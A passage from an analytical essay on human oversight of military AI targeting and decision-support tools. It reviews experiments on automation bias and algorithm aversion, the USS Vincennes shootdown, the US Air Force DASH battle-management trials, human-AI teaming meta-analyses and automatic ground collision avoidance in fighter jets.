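| Catches half the errors but is often wrongly suspicious | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 86 |
| Distinguishes well | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 96 |

In the third row, the total is four lower than if nobody had checked, even though the operator catches half of the machine's mistakes.

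In the table, a wrongful strike and a wrongful refusal count as equally bad, but most people would not weigh them equally. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad, approving everything causes a harm of 200, from 10 wrongful strikes. The operator in the third row approves 5 wrongful strikes and refuses 9 good targets, for a harm of 109, which is still worse than the harm of 90 from refusing all 100 recommendations. Only the last operator, with a harm of 42, does better than both approving everything and refusing everything.

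The same holds for any weighting. If an operator rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so that *d* equals *f*, the expected harm always falls between the harm from approving everything and the harm from refusing everything. The operator can do better than both only by telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just by rejecting more of them.

An approval rate is a poor measure of an operator's judgment. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an operator who approves 90 may have rejected exactly the 10 wrong ones and made no mistakes. An operator who rejects 10 at random has the same approval rate but will make 18 mistakes on average, approving 9 wrong recommendations and rejecting 9 correct ones.

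### Why a more reliable system can produce more errors

If the system is right 99 times out of 100, an operator has to be even more discriminating to improve on it. With equal weights, *d* must now be more than 99 times *f*. Errors also take longer to find. If each check takes five minutes and exposes any mistake, an operator finds an average of one error every 50 minutes with the 90% system and one about every eight hours with the 99% system. Few people stay attentive for that long without finding anything.

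Experiments suggest that people pay less attention when automation is always accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that people keep checking an aid that sometimes fails.

Improving the system increases the total number of errors only if operators lose enough vigilance to outweigh the gain in accuracy. In 1,000 recommendations, the 90% system gets 100 wrong. If an alert operator catches 80 of those, 20 get through. If engineers then improve the system to 97% and the operator stops checking, all 30 wrong recommendations get through, so the better software leads to more wrongful strikes. At 99%, only 10 would get through, fewer than at the start, even with nobody checking.

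Averages can also be misleading because errors tend to occur in clusters. Software that has worked well for months may fail repeatedly when the enemy starts using decoys or the first snow falls. The operator then responds to these failures with habits formed while the software was working well.

### Following wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test of these ideas in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practiced five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. After most answers they received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that this teammate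 had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overrate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

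The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the curve suggests. The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than bias. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The share of changes that were for the better is a more direct measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose with background in AI, from about half to nearly 70%.

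Participants did not always prefer machines, either. The human analyst changed more minds than the algorithm when the advisers were well tested, but the algorithm changed more when they were still in testing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. The percentages are based on different sets of trials.

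| Result | Trials counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 for cadets, 1,592 for civilians) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, adjusted for differences between participants | Only easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong (870 in total) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change the answer after correct AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

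The figures in the first row understate the risk because the advice was correct in about half of those trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The second row is more useful because it covers only the trials in which the machine was wrong. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

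Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion. The figures do not support their conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever made cadets less prone to bias did not make them more willing to follow good advice. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so someone who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the same from the AI was counted as rejecting correct advice. About half of the 516 cadet trials should have come with correct advice, and the 229 supposed rejections would make up nearly nine-tenths of those. Since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, most of these "rejections" were probably agreement. How often either group rejected good advice remains unknown.

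The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had less reason to trust their first impression. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the difference remained, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective. The results are consistent with that, but they don't separate the effect of training from the effects of who enters West Point and when each group took the test.

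Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit would be sensible with real equipment, but it could not help the cadets here, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of how the adviser was described.

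The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It was also a short picture quiz with no lives at stake. Most importantly, participants never had a long run of correct advice to get used to, so the experiment provides little evidence about an officer who stops checking recommendations in her second month.

### Random advice on whether to kill

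*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants kept or reversed their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

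When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Across these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Making the robot more human-like had little effect. When a machine only displayed its verdict in a text box, participants still reversed their identification 65.1% of the time.

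The robot's agreement also raised confidence by about 16 percentage points among participants who kept their answer, although that agreement carried no information. An officer in a command post could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation from a second source.

Whether this was overtrust depends on the standard. The robot deserved no trust, but the participants never learned whether it had been right, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and believes an adviser is more capable has good reason to defer. The participants' mistake was believing, with almost no evidence, that the robot was competent. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show how much of the deference was specific to machines. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not a model of military targeting, and their participants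 were students and online volunteers.

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024 and found that machine advice, whether right or wrong, made no significant difference to whether they decided correctly. Each cadet played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying for example a rifle or a camera. The cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

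The experiments differ in how much participants could see, which may explain some of the difference in their results. The Australian cadets could look at the rifle. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and they deferred to the machine in most cases. The participants who identified aircraft were in between, with a picture to check but only a few seconds to check it. The tasks and the people also differed in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, it matters for targeting, because an officer who receives only a label and a map position is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian cadets.

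### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion can also develop step by step. Operators remember the software's obvious mistake but don't notice its many correct answers. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that one failure increases distrust even of a normally very reliable system. Operators then go back to their own eyes and experience. Dobos and colleagues think people trust these partly because they have relied on them all their lives. Refusing can also feel safer than acting. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same.

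The harm from rejecting a correct recommendation depends on what the machine recommended. An officer who refuses a recommendation to strike leaves intact a launcher that may later kill people on the officer's own side. Distrust of software can also harm civilians, because an officer who dismisses a warning that a building is full of them may strike it and kill them.

The best evidence of aversion to machine recommendations among military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants approved strikes more readily when intelligence officers recommended them than when the system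 did, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. According to the study's abstract, which Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

Shereshevsky uses the result to criticize lawyers and ethicists who assume that people will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. The result is strong evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines. But the experiments compared two sources of advice, and participants could prefer the human source and still approve advice from both too readily. That preference may also be justified, since it counts as algorithm aversion only if the system's advice deserved at least as much trust. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce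 months of daily use, so the study does not settle what happened in Gaza, where press reports of approvals within seconds are disputed.

Senior officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied the features of hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions and measured how each feature changed the officers' trust. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Lushenko concludes that these officers do not defer uncritically. But the survey recorded only what they said about hypothetical systems, and an officer who sincerely holds these views may still stop checking a real system after a thousand correct recommendations.

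In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants faced a military moral dilemma with advice from a robot or a human. Many doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly, but their own accounts are poor evidence of this because people who approve reflexively may not know they are doing so.

### The USS Vincennes

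Kahn and colleagues use the USS Vincennes as their example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this identification with their own mistaken judgment.

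The US Navy's official investigation supports only part of this account. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had only minutes to decide, and he ordered the launch. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data. The naval officers in the experiments Heller cites had a similar bias towards confirming evidence.

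However, Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code but had not identified it as an airliner. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. There is also little sign that they distrusted the system. They misread or misreported its data, and the captain acted on what they told him. Correct machine data therefore did not inform his decision, which is the outcome that Kahn and colleagues worry about, but nobody knowingly rejected a machine's advice.

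The equipment also contributed to the mistake. One operator reported a military transponder code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the signal probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left, because the operator's equipment was still set to read signals from there. Within a few minutes, the crew had relied too much on one reading and given too little weight to another.

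## Which tasks can be automated so that operators judge better

The United States did not say which "basic tasks" automation should take over to give operators more time to judge. Its argument depends on five premises, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

1. An operator's attention is limited. Researchers can test this by adding a second task and seeing whether the first one suffers.
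2. Basic tasks take up much of that attention. A minute-by-minute record of a shift would show how much.
3. Automating these tasks releases attention. The evidence has to be a measurement of workload, meaning the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and time, and it has to include the effort of supervising the automation.
4. The operator spends the released attention on understanding the situation. Experimenters can check this by pausing a simulation and asking what is where and what will probably happen next.
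5. Decisions improve as a result. Showing this takes a comparison with known right answers, including cases in which the machine is wrong.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The third holds only if supervising the automation takes less effort than the work it replaces. The fourth is the weakest, because a tool can save operators time without determining how they use that time. Supporters of automation mostly offer evidence of speed, which is relevant only to the third premise.

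### A time budget

The time an operator has for each decision is

time per decision = (total time − remaining manual work − time spent monitoring the automation) ÷ number of decisions.

Suppose an intelligence officer has two hours to decide on 12 proposed targets. Converting coordinates, copying reports between systems and requesting sensors takes her 84 minutes, which leaves 36, or three minutes per target. New software cuts this manual work to 24 minutes, which would leave her eight minutes per target if the software needed no checking. But it sometimes misreads a report or drops a request, and she spends another 24 minutes finding and correcting such mistakes. She then has 72 minutes left, or six per target, twice as long as before.

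A less reliable tool that needed 60 minutes of monitoring would put her back at three minutes per target. She could also go from six minutes to eight by no longer checking the software, so time per target is highest when she doesn't supervise it at all. This measure also ignores how the time is divided. Six uninterrupted minutes are enough to replay a video and call another analyst, but six minutes split into 20-second intervals between alerts may not be enough for either.

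Researchers have used partly automated cars to study what people do with freed attention. The results on workload conflict. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found a poor level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that, with either kind of automation, drivers who took up other tasks had less situation awareness, or understanding of the traffic around them, than manual drivers. An officer with unanswered messages on a second screen faces the same temptation to take up other tasks, and her superiors may well expect her to do so.

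### Four stages that a machine can take over

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the attack on the missile truck, searching drone video is part of the first stage and labelling the truck a launcher is part of the second. At the third stage, software would recommend a strike with a particular aircraft and bomb. At the fourth, it would release and steer the bomb.

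Each stage can be automated to a different degree. At the stage of choosing an action, software may list several options, recommend one, act unless a person objects, or act without human input. Software can also do all of one stage and none of the next. For example, it may identify the truck and leave a person to decide what to do about it without a recommendation.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it covered a later stage or gave the machine more authority within a stage. In 14 of the experiments, students did simulated work such as tracking faults in a plant or directing air traffic. Few experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step,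 and 0 means no relation.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

The result in the first row is why organizations buy automation. The second row, on workload, supports the third premise only weakly. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average fall was just short of statistical significance. Workload can rise when supervising the machine takes more effort than doing the task did.

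Situation awareness is the closest test of the fourth premise, and on average it fell. It fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The average decline is only just statistically significant, and the measure also counted errors of omission and commission, so it partly reflects automation bias. Even so, if operators routinely turned spare attention into understanding, more than two of the 11 experiments should have shown a gain.

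The largest losses appeared between the second stage and the third, when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure is less reliable because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, and the comparison was made after the main results were in. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that people keep the situation in mind by thinking through the options. When the machine chooses for them, they can skip this step and then have little to go on if it stops working.

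The meta-analysis found that each further step of automation tended to improve routine work and worsen the response to failure. It found no safe middle level, so the right amount of automation depends on how often the machine fails and how bad the failures are. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think these behave in ways nobody can foresee from simple ones. They would rather derive design principles from observing real systems. Their doubt applies equally to laboratory results that favor automation.

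### Whether identifying a target is a basic task

In the four-stage scheme, identifying a target is part of analysis, the second stage, which comes before the large losses begin. The scheme therefore seems to support automating it. The United States wrote that autonomy had "already been used sensibly" in identifying targets, selecting them, and determining whether and when to engage them. That list covers tasks from the second and third stages without distinguishing between the two.

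The boundary between analysing information and recommending an action is also less clear in an attack than in a laboratory. Participants in experiments who received an automated analysis still had to choose what to do. In an attack, a commander may have already made that choice by putting missile launchers at the top of the priority list and approving strikes on them in open country. Once software labels a truck there as a launcher, the operator has little left to decide. The label has the effect of a recommendation, although formally the software has only analysed information.

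Identification also covers very different kinds of questions. A receiver can identify a model of radar from its frequencies and pulses better than a person can. Telling a launcher from a water tanker is harder, but the answer still does not depend on anyone's plans. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, so an operator who leaves that question to a machine gives up some of the judgment that the automation was supposed to make room for.

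Tedium is a poor guide to whether a task is basic. Software can follow a truck through traffic for an hour, but an analyst who does this tedious work by hand may see the truck stop outside a school and children climb out. The Reaper crew in the earlier example learned when the family next door was away by watching a building for two days. If software had watched the building and reported only the target's movements, the crew would have saved two days but would not have learned when the family was away, which was the fact that mattered most.

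A better test is to count a task as basic if mistakes are easy to catch and doing it by hand teaches the operator nothing that the decision requires. Converting coordinates, calculating fuel and filling in logs all pass. Tracking passes in empty desert but often fails in a town. Recognizing a vehicle type passes if the operator can see an error in the picture, but not if the operator gets only a label or if the strike destroys the evidence of the mistake.

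Some experimental evidence supports automating target identification while leaving weapon release to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested an arrangement in which a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error differed between these pilots and pilots under full automation, but both groups tracked more accurately than pilots working by hand. Pilots who controlled weapon release also responded faster on the monitoring task than those under full automation. The paper concluded that pilots should keep this control because they perform better with it, apart from any moral reason. However, these gains in tracking accuracy and reaction time are not evidence that a pilot will notice when the computer has identified the wrong vehicle.

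The meta-analysis also included experiments on drones. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2007) studied one operator supervising several drones, and Gloria Calhoun, Mark Draper and Heath Ruff (2009) had Air Force personnel who were new to the task route drones. The degree of automation did not affect situation awareness in either experiment. That is better than a decline, but the argument that automation frees attention predicts an improvement. One person cannot fly several drones by hand, so the job requires automation, and the operator needs much of the attention freed from one drone for the others.

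### The US Air Force's battle-management experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks during an operation. The experiments are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one step of the work, while battle managers point out flaws. Crews of battle managers then use the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

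The figures for the first sprint come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Those for the second come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and from *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, an article by the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), covers the third.

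| Experiment | Step given to software | People without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding what could be done about an object or event | One scenario worked through by hand | Decisions seven times as fast, twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Software about as often wrong as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing the best weapon for an identified target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Software about as often wrong as people; one tool's recommendations about 70% valid |
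| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drawing up complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under one minute | 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

The gains in speed are too large to dismiss, although the reported figures differ. For DASH 2, Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference from the number of plans produced per minute, while the Air Force officer in charge said recommendations arrived sixteen times faster. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* said each task took about ten minutes without AI. In DASH 1, the crew worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the tools, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

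Error rates are harder to interpret. Major General Robert Claude said the software's mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle, such as failing to plan for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Finding such a mistake takes expertise and time, and that time counts as monitoring in the time budget. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. No crew could have read about 300 solutions in the three minutes available for each problem. The tools ranked their solutions, and in practice the ranking determined which ones a person would consider.

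The comparison in DASH 3, 97% against 48%, needs the most care. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately stressed the crews and given them problems outside their normal training, involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. The people had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas Ohlund noted that "the computer does not forget". The company behind the best tool had reworked the entire briefing package, including the spreadsheets, so that its software could read it. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational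 use.

These caveats make the gap smaller but probably don't remove it. The more serious difficulty for the argument that automation frees attention for better decisions is that DASH 3 compared machine-made plans with human-made ones, and did not report whether people made better decisions once the machine had done the planning. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If the crews used the time saved to complete those plans, the argument would have some support, but the published results do not include the quality of the plans after people had worked on them.

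It is also unclear which tasks count as basic. Colonel Jonathan Zall, another officer in the program, said that the AI was freeing operators for "informed, high-level decisions that require moral judgement". But according to an Air Force release on MilitarySpot, the step automated in DASH 1 was determining which actions are "possible, permissible and desirable". Whether an action is possible depends on range, fuel and weapons. Whether it is permissible depends on the law and the rules of engagement, and whether it is desirable depends on what the commander wants. Software can apply rules that a commander has written down in advance, but deciding what is permissible or desirable is the kind of decision that Zall said the operators would be free to make.

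Two further experiments followed in 2026. The first, in May, linked three tools so that software identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and drew up courses of action, which extended the software's role from the second stage of automation well into the third. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six, so at least some of the saved time went into more taskings. After the July experiment, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed team of people and machines can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley reports her remark in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* without workload figures. Researchers had also collected workload data during DASH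 2, and publishing it would be the easiest way to test the third premise on the people the argument is about.

### When people and AI do better together

Research outside the military has gone further in comparing humans and AI working together with either working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

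People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses occurred in decision tasks, where participants picked from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or drawing, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though that result could be due to chance. Approving or refusing a strike is a decision task, and drafting a plan is closer to a creation task.

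The result depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, using the same design and AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, and that people who are bad at it do not.

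The DASH 3 crews, whose own plans were viable half the time, are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Suppose they reviewed a set of plans of which 97% were viable, and passing a bad plan counted the same as rejecting a good one. They would improve the result only if they rejected bad plans at more than 32 times the rate at which they rejected good ones. They might still contribute something the score leaves out. A tactically valid plan can kill too many civilians for what it achieves, and a person may see that even if they aren't good at fuel calculations.

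The right comparison also depends on what is allowed. If the law or a commander's policy requires a person to decide, the machine cannot be used alone, so the relevant comparison is between people with its help and people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison where full automation is ruled out on legal, ethical or safety grounds. The American argument needs only the weaker result that people decide better with the machine than without it. But people can achieve that result by copying a good machine, without using their own judgment.

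In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The freed-attention argument is about a different arrangement, in which the machine does some subtasks and the person does others. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance this way. On average, they showed a small gain over the better of the person or the machine alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large benefit.

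Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The results from 420 papers were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Better models have therefore not removed the problem. This time, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both measures. This is the most encouraging evidence so far for the American argument, but the association may not be causal, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple classifiers, so the older experiments may be a better guide to software that labels vehicles in drone video.

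Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback they tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). The uncertainty interval for the difference just includes zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback. If the pattern is real, people can learn when to rely on a machine, provided they find out how their decisions turned out. Berger and colleagues add that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A strike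 can leave operators with such feedback, for example when a burned-out truck could have been either a launcher or a tanker.

### Fatigue, lost skill and the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the problems that arise when automation relieves operators of routine work. The article is about industrial plants and aircraft, but it applies with little change to a targeting cell. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people to supervise the automation and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

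Supervising is also tiring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The 24 minutes of monitoring in the officer's budget are therefore not equivalent to 24 minutes of copying reports. Copying is dull, but it keeps her busy, and she notices when she stops. When she monitors a screen of correct outputs, her attention can lapse without any sign, and a workload questionnaire might even record the lapse as an improvement.

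Skills fade when people do not use them, and a person's ability to check a task depends largely on being able to do it. An officer who has compared hundreds of vehicles with reference pictures can see that a label is wrong before she can say why. A successor who has only ever received labels knows less about what to look for, even with more time to look. This effect takes years to appear, so a two-week experiment cannot detect it in experienced crews, who learned their skills by doing the work that the tools are meant to take over.

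Some operators never had the skill. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he was not trained to make full use of the other services' weapons and sensors that the software included in its options. He saw this as a reason to want the software, which suggested possibilities he would not have thought of. But his lack of training is also a reason to doubt that he could tell a good suggestion involving a destroyer from a bad one.

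Automation also changes which decisions reach a person. Suppose that eight of the officer's original 12 targets were easy and took one minute each, while four were hard and took seven minutes each, filling her 36 minutes. Now the software settles the easy cases and her staff replace them with hard ones, so she still has 12 decisions to make. She needs 84 minutes but has 72. Although she no longer does any basic tasks and her average time per decision has doubled from three minutes to six, she has one minute less for each hard case than she had before automation.

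## Functions that act without the operator's approval

The Air Force's planning tools wait for a person to accept a plan, but other functions act without approval, usually because a person would be too slow, out of contact or unconscious. The United States argued in 2018 that algorithms can carry out people's intentions even when they take control away from them, and it gave a safety system for fighter aircraft as its example.

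### Taking the controls from a pilot

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may lose track of their height while concentrating on a target, or faint in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and the system entered service on F-16s in 2014.

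The software continuously compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it, and gets the controls back once the aircraft is safe. On one training flight, a student in the Arizona Air National Guard fainted during a high-speed maneuver, and his F-16 dived. The software leveled the wings and began to pull up. The student then woke and pulled harder himself.

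An unconscious pilot cannot control the aircraft or make decisions, but it is safe to assume that he wants to live, and the system carries out that intention by taking over. It also meets the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because it climbs when a collision is imminent and otherwise does not intervene. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter units, lists among the design rules that the system should activate only when it has to, so it waits until the last moment.

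Lockheed Martin, on an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Counting saves means judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, and people disagree about that. Of three F-22 incidents, Lockheed Martin counts one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

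Automatic ground collision avoidance is about as favorable a case as an advocate of automation could choose. Almost every pilot on every flight wants to avoid hitting the ground, and almost no competing goal matters as much. A needless activation usually interrupts a training run or an attack for only a few seconds. Terrain stays where it is mapped and cannot act to deceive the software. The system also protects the same pilot whose intention it carries out.

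A commander's intention to kill depends on many conditions. For example, the commander may want to destroy a vehicle only if it is a launcher, no bus has pulled up beside it and the war is still on. If a weapon fires needlessly, it may kill someone who never agreed to bear the risk, and the enemy has strong reason to deceive the weapon's sensors. The aircraft system proves that a machine can take control from a person and still serve that person's purpose, but it provides no evidence that a weapon can recognize when a commander would want it to fire.

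### What the person decides and what the machine settles

Weapons differ greatly in how much they leave open at launch. The table compares five American examples.

| Weapon | What people decide beforehand | What the machine settles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin, an anti-tank missile | Which vehicle to hit, and when | The path to that vehicle |
| Sense and Destroy Armor, an artillery shell | Which patch of ground to hit, and when | Which vehicle on that patch to hit |
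| HARM, an anti-radar missile | Which radar or kind of radar to attack, and from where | How to reach the source of the signal, and in some uses which source to attack |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s | Where to search for a ship beyond the horizon | Which ship to attack, if it finds one |
| Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun | When to switch it on and what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to shoot, and when |

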